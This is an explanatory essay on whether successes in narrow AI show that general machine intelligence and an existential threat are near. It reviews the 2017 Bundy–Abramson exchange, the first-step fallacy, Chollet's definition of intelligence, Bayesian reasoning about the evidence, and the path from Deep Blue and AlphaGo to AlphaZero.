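# Do Successes in Narrow AI Show That General Machine Intelligence, and a Threat to Humanity, Are Near?

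## The 2017 dispute and the terms it turns on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what otherwise takes human intelligence. Most of its famous successes before the 2020s were narrow AI systems, which perform well in one domain, such as chess, but cannot work outside it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine able to do almost any intellectual task that a human can, though some definitions require it to do all of them. Computer scientists have long disagreed about whether success with narrow AI shows that AGI is near, and about whether either could endanger humanity.

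Most of that disagreement appears in a brief 2017 exchange in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals. Alan Bundy's *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) responded to warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and others that AI might threaten the human race. Bundy, who had been at the University of Edinburgh since 1971 and worked on automated reasoning, argued that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these threaten individual people but not humanity as a whole. Two months later the magazine printed an objection from a reader, Myriam Abramson of Arlington, Virginia, with Bundy's reply.

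### Bundy's argument

Bundy begins with the singularity, the supposed point at which AI exceeds human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that it would happen in about 2045, based on Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. Bundy replies that speed and memory are not enough, because progress in AI also needs new algorithms and concepts.

Bundy's deeper objection is that the prediction rests on a picture of intelligence as a single scale, rather like IQ, on which every animal species has a place and AI is slowly climbing. He follows the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman in replacing the scale with a space of many dimensions. A machine can then score high on one dimension and zero on the others, so a high score on one doesn't guarantee anything about the rest. This is a good reason to distrust the single scale, but separate dimensions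 can still be correlated, as height and weight are in people, so we would have to measure whether an AI's abilities rise together.

He gives four examples. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Boss, a self-driving car from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, won a 2007 race in simulated city traffic that DARPA, the American defence research agency, organized. IBM's Watson beat champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. None of these systems could do another's job, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo needed a person to make their moves on the board.

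Bundy anticipates two objections. The first is that engineers reuse their techniques. IBM was adapting Watson to healthcare and other fields, and DeepMind had built programs for other board games along similar lines. Bundy answers that each new application is as narrow as the last. The second is that someone might connect many narrow systems through what he calls a "Big Switch", which sends each task to the program that can handle it. He says researchers generally think this inadequate because people routinely combine several mental processes on one task, while the switch only chooses which program to use.

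Bundy argues that anyone who meets a human Go champion can reasonably expect a clever person, and that people carry this expectation over to the machine. In a 2020 interview, Archives of IT's *Alan Bundy Full Interview Transcript*, he attributed the mistake to people's experience of intelligent agents, which comes from humans and other animals, which are generalists. He called the AI successes "idiot savants" and gave the example of a program for diagnosing heart disease that, when given a patient with cancer, will report a peculiar heart disease. On this account, the harm comes from users believing a system can do more than it can. Bundy wants AI systems to contain a model of their own limits, warn users who stray beyond them and explain their reasoning, and he wants designers to have a duty to ensure this.

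Bundy thinks that science can understand all of human cognition and that machines could then reproduce it. He told Archives of IT that he started a project to automate a kind of geometrical reasoning after the physicist Roger Penrose presented a proof of that kind in Edinburgh as something no machine could manage. He doubts that general machine intelligence is near, largely because he has lived through several cycles of inflated hope. One ended with the Lighthill Report of the early 1970s, a critical review of British AI research, after which funding fell and his own department shrank. That record is a fair reason to discount confident forecasts, but a weaker reason to think that a new method has the limits of the old ones.

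The article's title also goes further than its text. Bundy concedes that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people gave it the autonomy to unleash weapons of mass destruction, and he cites the American missile-defence plan of 1983 as a near miss. He lists the automation of most human employment as "another potential existential threat", but he expects people to direct a coalition of narrow systems and step in when one of them meets a problem it can't handle. Over time, he thinks, the systems' areas of competence will widen and their areas of dumbness will shrink but never vanish.

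### What Abramson objected to

Abramson's letter appeared in the April 2017 issue of *Communications of the ACM* under the heading "Consider Indirect Threats of AI, Too". It is two paragraphs long and makes two separate complaints.

In her exchange with Bundy, Abramson objects that four celebrated systems do not represent the whole field. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had brought computer vision and speech recognition to scores comparable with human performance on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. AI was already used in surveillance systems and in household assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Echo. In response to Bundy's remark about Deep Blue and AlphaGo, she adds that DeepMind had built a game-playing program that saw the board and moved the pieces itself. Given all this, she writes, one can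 imagine general intelligence in the near future, spread through communication networks, computer interfaces and millions of connected devices.

The complaint is partly right. A speech recognizer and an image classifier are both narrow systems, and a long list of narrow systems does not amount to a general one. But Bundy's examples, Deep Blue, Boss and Watson, came from separate engineering efforts, whereas one family of methods was behind her examples, the advances in vision, speech and games. Her examples therefore show, as Bundy's do not, that a method can carry over from task to task even when no single program built with it does.

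Abramson's other complaint is about logic. She says the narrow design of four well-known applications does not show that smart machines are no threat to humanity. They threaten it "in indirect ways", she says, but she names almost no mechanism. Surveillance comes closest, though she mentions it to show how far AI has spread and does not say what disaster it would lead to. Other contributors to the magazine were more specific. According to a later letter, *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, the computer scientist David Lorge Parnas had warned in October 2017 that AI could make humans superfluous and help authoritarian regimes to centralize power.

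Bundy's reply disputes the word "design". He says AI systems are narrow because nobody has yet achieved AGI, a goal that "still looks distant", and not just because their makers chose to keep them narrow. He then treats her letter as an example of the error he had described, extrapolating from spectacular success in a narrow area to general success elsewhere. This has force against her remarks about general intelligence in the near future, but it doesn't answer her point about logic. If many narrow systems in wide use could do grave harm together, they could do so whether engineers kept them narrow on purpose or could do no better.

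### Other positions in the same magazine

Bundy had leaned on an earlier article by two senior figures in the field. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, wrote as the current and former presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. They reported steady progress on separate "wedges" of intelligence, such as vision and planning, and surprisingly little on general intelligence. Most of their attention went to five classes of near-term risk:

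- Bugs: programming errors in AI software, including bad behaviour in situations that its makers did not foresee.
- Cyberattacks: intrusions in which, for example, an adversary manipulates the data from which a system learns.
- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice": a system that obeys an instruction too literally, like a self-driving car that hears "as quickly as possible" and drives to the airport at 125 miles per hour.
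- Shared autonomy: failures when control passes between machine and person, as in airline accidents after pilots took over from an autopilot without a clear grasp of the situation.
- Socioeconomic effects: changes in jobs and in the distribution of wealth.

Bundy says that all these threats come from AI that is too dumb. That fits the bugs and the speeding car but not the last item, people losing work to machines that do it well, which *Rise of Concerns About AI* ties to "increasingly competent automation". The same article is closer to Abramson than to Bundy when it says that an autonomous system with access to weapons, large parts of the financial markets or devices that synthesize biological molecules would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks. On superintelligence, meaning machines far beyond human ability in nearly every field, Dietterich and Horvitz doubt that an AI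 could set off an intelligence explosion by repeatedly redesigning itself, because computational complexity limits what algorithms can learn and work out. They still want computer scientists to study any route to a loss of control, even one they judge very unlikely and far off.

Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, published in the same issue as Bundy's paper, reached a similar verdict from the state of deep learning at the time. They observed that almost all its advances depended on large amounts of human-labelled data and came in specialized tasks such as image recognition. No system improved itself in a continuing loop, and progress came in irregular spurts, which did not support an exponential curve. They also discuss the thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips and which ends up using every resource, humans included. In their view, such arguments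 rest on "mere logical possibility", whereas scientists understand climate change and gene editing well enough to estimate the danger.

Dubhashi and Lappin weaken this last argument by admitting that nobody can easily compute a meaningful probability for the singularity, then calling that probability "exceedingly small". The lack of a good estimate counts against confident reassurance as well as alarm. They worry more about employment, citing reports that automation could eliminate up to half the jobs in some Western economies within a few decades, and they warn of a major public policy crisis. Lappin has kept these priorities. According to the publisher's announcement, *Urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats, scientist reveals*, his 2025 book sets aside fears of superintelligence and focuses on technology monopolies, disinformation and lost jobs.

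Martin Smith of McLean, Virginia, was the first reader to object, a month before Abramson. Smith's letter, "Address the Consequences of AI in Advance", appeared in the March 2017 issue of *Communications of the ACM* and responded to both February articles. Smith grants that raw computing power does not bring human-like intelligence and that solving a narrow problem is different from solving problems in general, but argues that computer science may be just one conceptual breakthrough away from AGI. Once someone works out the architecture of general intelligence, Smith argues, existing sensors, algorithms, robots and computing power will quickly come into play. The breakthrough could come tomorrow or in ten years, so Smith considers it not premature to study the consequences. Unlike Abramson, Smith does not treat narrow successes as evidence that the breakthrough is close, only as a reason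 that AGI would follow it sooner. But Smith gives no reason to think that only one breakthrough is missing rather than five.

### Four steps

The authors talk past one another partly because "AI is a threat to humanity" can be the end of more than one argument. It helps to separate four steps:

1. *From one task to other tasks.* Success in one domain is a reason to expect success in others, by the same system or by the method that built it.
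2. *From many successes to AGI soon.* A growing list of successes is a reason to expect AGI before long.
3. *From AGI to a threat to humanity.* If AGI arrives, it could bring extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent loss of human control over the future.
4. *From pervasive AI short of AGI to a threat to humanity.* Systems that are not general could bring about the same outcomes through the ways people use them, rely on them and connect them.

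The first three steps form a chain, so refuting any one of them answers the argument from AI's success at Go to human extinction. Step 4 is independent of them and could be sound even if AGI were a century away.

| | 1. One task to others | 2. Successes to AGI soon | 3. AGI to a threat to humanity | 4. Pervasive AI to a threat to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundy | Rejects | Rejects; AGI is possible but distant | Calls the threat very remote; does not argue the step itself | Rejects in general; allows for machines in charge of weapons and, potentially, for mass automation |
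| Abramson | Accepts, from the spread of deep learning | Accepts as imaginable | Does not argue it | Accepts, with almost no mechanism |
| Dietterich and Horvitz | Do not argue it; see progress in separate areas | Reject | Very unlikely and far off, but worth study | Accept serious danger; do not say that it extends to humanity |
| Dubhashi and Lappin | Reject | Reject | A logical possibility only | See a grave social threat, which they do not call existential |
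| Smith | Grants Bundy's objection | Thinks AGI may be one breakthrough away, at an unknown date | Leaves it open and urges study | Does not address it |

Bundy and Abramson disagree most on steps 1 and 2, where each takes a definite side. They disagree less on step 4 than their rhetoric suggests, because Bundy describes the mechanisms that Abramson leaves out but treats them as exceptions.

Two kinds of system absent from the 2017 texts have since changed what the steps are about. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text, and LLMs are the basis of most general-purpose AI in 2026. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps with tools to reach a goal, with little human input. LLMs learn mostly from unlabelled text, so one of Dubhashi and Lappin's reasons for doubt no longer applies. The word "narrow" is also harder to apply to LLMs. Bundy's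 test was whether the chess machine could drive a car or answer quiz questions, and a single LLM can answer the quiz, write a program and summarize a contract. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a preprint that rejects the case for existential risk, still describes generative models as narrow. Calling an LLM narrow now means that it lacks some other property of general intelligence, which is a different claim and needs different evidence.

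Some researchers offer such evidence against step 2. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* describes their doubts that current machine-learning methods can reach general intelligence, which rest on weaknesses in long-term planning, generalization beyond the training data, continual learning, memory, reasoning about causes, and action in the physical world. Step 3 now has a shorthand, "p(doom)", for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), many AI leaders and researchers think this probability rises with the arrival of AGI, which they regard as the forerunner of superintelligence. Nobody has a scientific way to calculate p(doom). Some people who quote a figure mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization, so the same figure can refer to different outcomes.

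## Whether the step from narrow to general is a fallacy

Inferring success on other tasks from success on one, and inferring that AGI is near from many successes, rely on the same kind of reasoning: a computer has done something for which people need intelligence, so computers will before long do the other things for which people need it. This is not a valid deduction, because a program can pass a test by a method that works on nothing else, and the pass alone does not show which method it used. A valid deduction would need another premise, for example that all intelligent tasks lie along a single path, so that progress on any of them brings AI closer to AGI. Critics have attacked that premise since the 1960s under the name of the first-step fallacy.

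### Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Mitchell

The name comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist who worked on machine translation in the 1950s and came to think that computers could translate only in simple or artificially arranged cases. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he held that getting a machine to do a new task badly is usually a far smaller step than then getting it to do the task correctly. People who see a computer do something new, even badly, tend to assume that patience and more engineering will fix the remaining problems.

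At a symposium in October 1967, Bar-Hillel planned to illustrate this with chess, where nobody should conclude from a computer's six or seven good opening moves that it can play the rest of the game. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert told the same audience that Richard Greenblatt, his colleague at MIT, had written a program that played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel admitted his blunder, then went to MIT and played the program himself. It answered each move within a second or so, always with a textbook reply. On the tenth move he got fed up and made a move no expert would recommend. The program ran for a minute and a half, then replied so badly that he was clearly going to win. He concluded that it was Greenblatt who had learned something, because the program's failures taught him to write better programs.

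The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied Bar-Hillel's point, which was about quality on a single task, to the distance between tasks. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his definition of the fallacy as the belief that AI research has been "inching along a continuum" towards its goal from the start, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. By 2012 Hubert Dreyfus had gone further and said there was no reason to think that AI was even possible. The analogy doesn't support that claim, because people did reach the moon, by a method that owed nothing to climbing trees. The monkey's failure to get closer also had no bearing on when they would reach it.

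Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists four fallacies that she thinks feed overconfidence about AI. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a 2021 workshop report that covers a talk of hers, describes the error as the idea that progress in one domain is ultimately progress toward domain-general AI. Her examples are descriptions of famous systems. Deep Blue was described as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was described as a step toward general intelligence. She thinks, as Dreyfus did, that the unexpected obstacle on the supposed continuum has always been common sense.

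Two of Mitchell's other fallacies explain why the inference is so tempting. One is the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Go is among the most demanding games people play, so on this assumption most other tasks should be easier for a machine that has mastered it. But machines have often done well at mathematics and board games while struggling with things a one-year-old does, such as perceiving objects and moving around. This counts against the inference from Go to housework. However, if machines first learn the things people find hard, success at Go is some reason to expect success in other difficult and highly formal subjects.

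The other is the "wishful mnemonic", the computer scientist Drew McDermott's term for a name that overstates what a program does. Mitchell applies the idea to benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension". Programs beat the human scores, which usually came from paid online workers, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. But many of these tests let programs find the right answers through statistical shortcuts. In such cases, the error occurs before anyone generalizes from narrow to general, because the program achieved less than the benchmark's name implies.

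Weak early results at a task have sometimes led to strong ones. Bar-Hillel was right about Greenblatt's program, but Deep Blue beat the world champion three decades later. Machine translation, Bar-Hillel's own field, also improved, and by 2021 Mitchell herself listed translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had proved relatively easy for machines. In both cases engineers got machines to do well what they had once done badly, but neither case shows that they got from one task to all the others, which is the step Dreyfus and Mitchell have in mind.

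### Many kinds of mind, and two things called skill

Aaron Sloman, on whom Bundy relies, offers an alternative to the picture of a single road from narrow to general intelligence. Ball (2022), in *The Book of Minds*, describes a 1984 paper in which Sloman asked for a more systematic account of minds that drew on what scientists had learned from animals and computers. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," Sloman wrote. Bundy cites a later paper, "Exploring design space and niche space". A design is roughly a way of building an agent, and a niche is a set of demands the agent has to meet. Different niches favour different designs, and no design is best for all of them. A chess computer fits its niche almost perfectly, but it makes little sense to ask how far along it is towards a human mind, which meets different demands.

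On Sloman's account, progress in one niche doesn't guarantee progress in others. Even so, a designer who finds a method that suits many niches has made progress in all of them. The account doesn't establish how wide a range of niches one design can suit, which is what the two sides of the 2017 dispute disagree about.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, drew a distinction that is more useful for judging particular systems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) separates skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he defines intelligence as that efficiency. His definition has four factors: the scope of tasks, how hard it is to generalize to them, the system's priors (the knowledge its makers build in) and its experience (the practice or data it receives). If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one that needed less built-in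 knowledge and less practice is more intelligent.

Skill alone can mislead because, as Chollet argues, developers with unlimited priors or training data can reach any level of performance at a chosen task with a system that generalizes poorly. Greenblatt's program seems to be a small example of this, since it played well while Bar-Hillel followed the book but badly as soon as he left it.

Chollet also explains why the inference works for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it very well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can expect that ability to help them with other tasks. A machine may have become good at chess in a way that no human could, so the expectation Bundy describes is sound for a human Go champion but not for AlphaGo. Chollet concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence in a machine, unless the task is to acquire new skills across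 a broad range of tasks.

*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that such a broad notion reduces to it. Chollet created a set of abstract puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure intelligence as he defined it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this approach could end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. It also warns of the opposite problem with definitions based only on performance, which existing systems may trivially satisfy.

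A larger difficulty in judging whether AGI is near is that AGI is usually defined by what a machine can do. If developers could train a machine to be skilled at nearly every intellectual task, it would be AGI by that standard, however inefficiently it had learned. We could still use Chollet's distinction to predict where the machine would have trouble, namely in tasks that nobody had thought to train it for.

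### How much a success should change the odds

An inference can be invalid as a deduction and still be a good bet. Almost everything people believe about the future comes from inferences of that sort, so the word "fallacy" settles only the question of certainty. It leaves open how strongly a given success supports the belief that AGI is near, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work that out:

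P(near | success) = P(success | near) × P(near) ÷ [P(success | near) × P(near) + P(success | far) × P(far)]

Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that AGI is near, meaning within ten years. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. A team of specialists then builds a program that wins at a difficult board game. The chance of such a win is 0.9 if AGI is near, and still 0.6 if AGI is far off, because a good team could probably have done it anyway. The new probability that AGI is near is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%.

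Now suppose that one program, without modification, learns a job its makers had never considered. The chance of this is again 0.9 if AGI is near, but only 0.1 if it is far off. The new probability that AGI is near is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. It is higher than the earlier 14% only because this result would be less likely than the earlier one if AGI were far off. Someone watching a match against a world champion can easily forget this, because a spectator notices how hard the feat is and not how many ways there are to achieve it.

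The ratio of the two chances, 1.5 for the board game and 9 for the unforeseen job, measures the strength of the evidence. Where a person ends up also depends on where they began:

| Probability that AGI is near, before | After the board-game win | After the unforeseen job |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 8% |
| 10% | 14% | 50% |
| 30% | 39% | 79% |

Two people can agree on how much evidence a success in narrow AI provides and still disagree about whether AGI is near. This may explain part of the disagreement between Bundy and Abramson.

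The successes on a long list are rarely independent, so together they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If five board-game wins were independent, meaning that each was equally likely whatever happened with the others, they would together raise a 10% probability that AGI is near to about 46%. But once engineers know that deep learning recognizes images, its success with speech is less surprising, and treating each new application as fresh evidence counts the same discovery several times. The list also leaves out tasks on which the method failed, since few people report those. It is better to treat the range of tasks the method can do as one piece of evidence, and to ask how likely a method with that range would be if AGI were far off.

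A method that works in many unlike fields is stronger evidence of progress toward general intelligence than a method that works in one, because there is no reason to expect a trick that exploits the structure of Go to help with speech. Success in many fields is not enough, though, if engineers built a separate program for each. Hand-tuning also weakens the evidence, since the engineers may have supplied the intelligence themselves, as Bar-Hillel thought Greenblatt had. The best tests are tasks that the system's designers did not know about, because nobody can tune a system for those or train it on them in advance.

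The 0.6 and the 0.1 are estimates, and history can change them. Anyone who believed in the 1960s that chess needed human-like thinking should have thought a machine champion very unlikely without AGI, and should have been impressed when one arrived. Deep Blue won largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and many people concluded that chess needs less human-like thinking than they had supposed. That was a reasonable conclusion, but a sceptic who says the same of every task a machine masters has a belief that no success could change.

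The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that each time someone gets a computer to do something, critics reply that it isn't thinking. AI researchers call this the "AI effect." Chollet answers that the critics are often right, because the intelligence was in the researchers who wrote the chess program and not in the program. His answer works for chess but could become an excuse for dismissing any success. Writing down both chances before the result is in would guard against this.

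### Replies to Dreyfus and Mitchell

In the earliest long reply to the sceptics, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) wrote that Dreyfus's facts were almost always wrong and that he declared impossible what a beginner could program. Despite its insults, the paper usefully separates three claims that Dreyfus conflated: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay only a little beyond what programs had already achieved. Papert observed that the first claim has no consequences for research until someone says where the limit is.

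Papert challenged Dreyfus's view of where the limit lay by citing an embarrassing defeat. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and then lost badly to Greenblatt's program, whose weakness Bar-Hillel later exposed. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. Papert offered him two interpretations. If the program's creditable play was not a significant development, then the limit lay beyond ordinary human ability, and researchers who hoped to reach that ability were not deluded. If it was significant, Dreyfus's way of locating the limit had failed, and nobody could know whether to trust it elsewhere.

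Papert made two other objections that have lasted well. Dreyfus tended to treat the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could solve the problem. He also ignored the size of computers, drawing conclusions about all digital machines from the small computers of the first decade without asking what a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Mitchell's own history supports Papert on this. She writes that multilayered neural networks had existed since the 1970s but could solve many previously unsolved problems only once they had huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

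Still, Papert refuted a claim about limits without refuting the objection to a single road from narrow to general AI. He even supplied evidence for the sceptics when he praised Arthur Samuel's checkers program. He said its scientific value was in showing that a very simple algorithm can sometimes get the same results as the "intuitive" human mind. If so, good play at checkers is little evidence that the rest of the human mind is within reach.

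*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a post on an online forum, argues against Mitchell that narrow tasks generalize a little. Once researchers had solved chess, they could apply the techniques to other problems that involve searching a tree of possible moves, and DeepMind went quickly from AlphaGo to MuZero, which could also play video games. This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks that building one narrow program doesn't help with building the next. However, it is about methods rather than the programs themselves, and the post limits the point to a certain class of tasks.

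The same post calls GPT-3 "kinda general" and offers a rough calculation. If chess is 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 is 1%, then GPT-3 is three orders of magnitude above chess but only two below 100%. The reviewer admits that the heuristic behind these numbers is dumb. The calculation also assumes that chess, GPT-3 and a human being can be placed on a single scale, which Mitchell denies, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

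A better argument about GPT-3 starts from few-shot learning. Users could put a few examples of a task into the model's input, and it would often continue the pattern without retraining, which Deep Blue could not do. By Chollet's standard this is closer to the right kind of evidence, since the user rather than the designer chose the task and the examples were few. The strength of the evidence depends on how many similar tasks were in the training text, because a model trained on a thousand versions of an exercise is using a skill its developers supplied through data. People probably do underestimate the gap between tasks with nearly unlimited data and tasks with very little, but it would be odd to equate a system that partly crosses that gap with a chess computer.

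The forum reviewer agrees with Mitchell's main point that the first-step fallacy is real. The reviewer adds that researchers tend to fit their methods too closely to particular tasks and to expect progress to continue at the same rate when they should expect diminishing returns.

### Whether present narrowness shows that generality is far off

The opposite inference is that general intelligence must be a long way off because today's systems are narrow. Abramson came close to challenging this inference when she accused Bundy of "a false premise". She was objecting to the step from narrowness to safety, but the same objection can be made to the step from narrowness to the remoteness of AGI. A program that can only play Go doesn't prove whether or not general programs are coming.

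Here too the question is how strong the evidence is, and that depends on how AGI would arrive. Suppose it would come from a late breakthrough, as Smith imagined in the letter to *Communications of the ACM*, so that systems would look narrow until shortly before it arrived. The chance of seeing only narrow systems today might then be 0.8 if AGI is less than ten years away and 0.95 if it is further off. A starting probability of 10% that AGI is near would fall only to just under 9%. If generality instead builds up by degrees, we would expect to see a good deal of it ten years ahead. The chance of seeing only narrow systems might then be 0.3 if AGI is near and still 0.95 if it is not, and the 10% would fall to about 3%.

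Narrowness is strong evidence that general intelligence is far off only if generality grows gradually. This is awkward for Dreyfus, who denied that AI progress runs along a continuum. Someone who thinks general intelligence needs a wholly different idea can't tell from the state of the old ones when that idea will come. Bundy is in a better position because he expects the areas in which machines are competent to widen little by little. He can say that he would have seen more widening by 2017 if AGI were close, but the same reasoning obliges him to think AGI more likely to be near as those areas widen.

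Besides the narrowness of AI's successes, Bundy cited the hype cycles he had lived through, and he asked why progress should be faster now than in the sixty years since the 1956 conference that launched the field. Like the enthusiasts' argument, this extrapolates from a few past cases to a new one, and it works only if the new case resembles the old ones.

The record of past disappointments is also a small sample. Mitchell's history has two completed waves of optimism, which ended in the 1970s and the late 1980s. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for cases where we know nothing except the record. If an event has failed to occur in *n* trials, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next. For two failed waves, that is 25%. If we instead count sixty years without AGI, the same assumptions give about 14% for the following decade. Neither estimate is very reliable,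 and the gap between them shows how much depends on what we count. But the record alone does not make the chance of AGI in the next wave or decade negligible.

Funding is an imperfect measure of progress. Bender (2026) attributes the periods of scarce funding, known as "AI winters," to earlier overpromising, so one could follow a decade of solid work if the results fell short of what was promised. In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer of Dreyfus's arguments held that past failures were also becoming less relevant to judging AI's prospects. The reviewer thought Dreyfus's more important argument was the general one, against the principle that moving from simple problems to complex ones is just moving from less to more.

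The cycles do show that researchers, investors and journalists are likely to be confident even when AGI is far off. They were confident in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, when it was at least decades away. By the reasoning in the board-game example, renewed confidence should therefore change our estimate very little. Bundy can ignore the excitement, but he can't count it as evidence that AGI is far off unless he thinks people get excited more often when the goal is distant.

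Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, argue that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change, rather than disagreements about the technologies themselves. The dispute over hype cycles fits this description fairly well, since Bundy sees another wave of the same kind and Abramson sees a new technique. But looking at why earlier waves failed can settle part of it. According to Mitchell, expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, were brittle in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on common sense that they had never put into the rules. She says the neural networks of the 1980s worked on simple examples but could not scale up to complex problems. Later networks did scale, so that cause no longer applies. Brittleness remained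 when Mitchell wrote, and she said it was still a matter of debate whether larger networks and more data would cure it or whether something more fundamental was missing.

In his best argument, which takes up only a few lines of his article, Bundy names common-sense reasoning as a key to general intelligence and cites a review by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus that found many intractable problems in it. Naming a specific obstacle gives both sides something to test, which a count of past disappointments does not. If systems keep failing at tasks that require common sense, however well they score elsewhere, Bundy's doubt about AGI gains support. If they start to handle everyday situations that nobody prepared them for, he would need to name another obstacle or give up the doubt.

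## What became of the game, vision and speech systems

The later history of the systems that Bundy and Abramson argued over in 2017 gives evidence about whether success at one task leads to success at others. We can ask whether each program itself took on new tasks and whether engineers reused its method elsewhere.

### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Deep Blue played chess by working through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. It scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function, which adds up features such as the value of the pieces. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), also credit a database of grandmaster games. Hsu (1999) explains in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that 480 custom chips supplied most of the computing power. The designers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, give an average speed of 200 million positions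 a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the human rate at about two positions a second.

Most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people. Slides on its design set out a plan to build in every evaluation term from chess books, plus extra terms for every known weakness of chess computers. Bundy dates the victory over Kasparov to 1996, but Deep Blue lost that year's match. According to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, IBM then gave its team a way to adjust the evaluation function between games, and the machine won the rematch in 1997. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was disappointed that the key had been computing power and not a deep understanding of chess, according to an editorial in *Communications of the ACM*.

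IBM retired Deep Blue after the match and never used it for anything else. The best programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, used the same kind of search as Deep Blue, but specialists had to write a new evaluation function and tune the search to the game.

That approach failed at Go, where a player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, against about 35 in chess, and where nobody could write a good evaluation function. AlphaGo learned one instead. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe three stages of training:

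1. A "policy network" learned to predict expert moves from 30 million positions in human games, and got 57% of them right.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted towards winning. It came to beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. A "value network" learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with a search that simulates many continuations. At each position *s* in a simulation it picks the move *a* with the highest value of

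Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) ÷ (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result of simulations through that move, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The program therefore starts with moves that look natural to an expert and shifts towards those that do well in the simulations. In its 2015 match with the European champion Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

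### Taking out the human knowledge

Over the next few years DeepMind removed one human contribution after another:

| Program | What it did without | What it played |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games and handcrafted board features | Go |
| AlphaZero | Devices specific to Go, such as exploiting the board's symmetry | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | The rules, as an input to its search | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari video games |

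AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. In each position the search produced better move probabilities, π, than the network's own, p, and training then reduced the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here *v* is the network's forecast of the result and *z* is the actual result. The network thus learned to imitate its own play with search added, which made the next round of search stronger. After three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, and played worse.

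AlphaZero is the best evidence in this history that a method can carry over from one task to another. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used almost identical settings for chess, shogi and Go, and gave the program only the rules. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training in which 5,000 specialized processors generated practice games. It then lost none of the games in a 100-game match. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well. Bundy was right about the programs, but by the end of 2017 AlphaZero had given Abramson a much better example of a general method than any in her letter.

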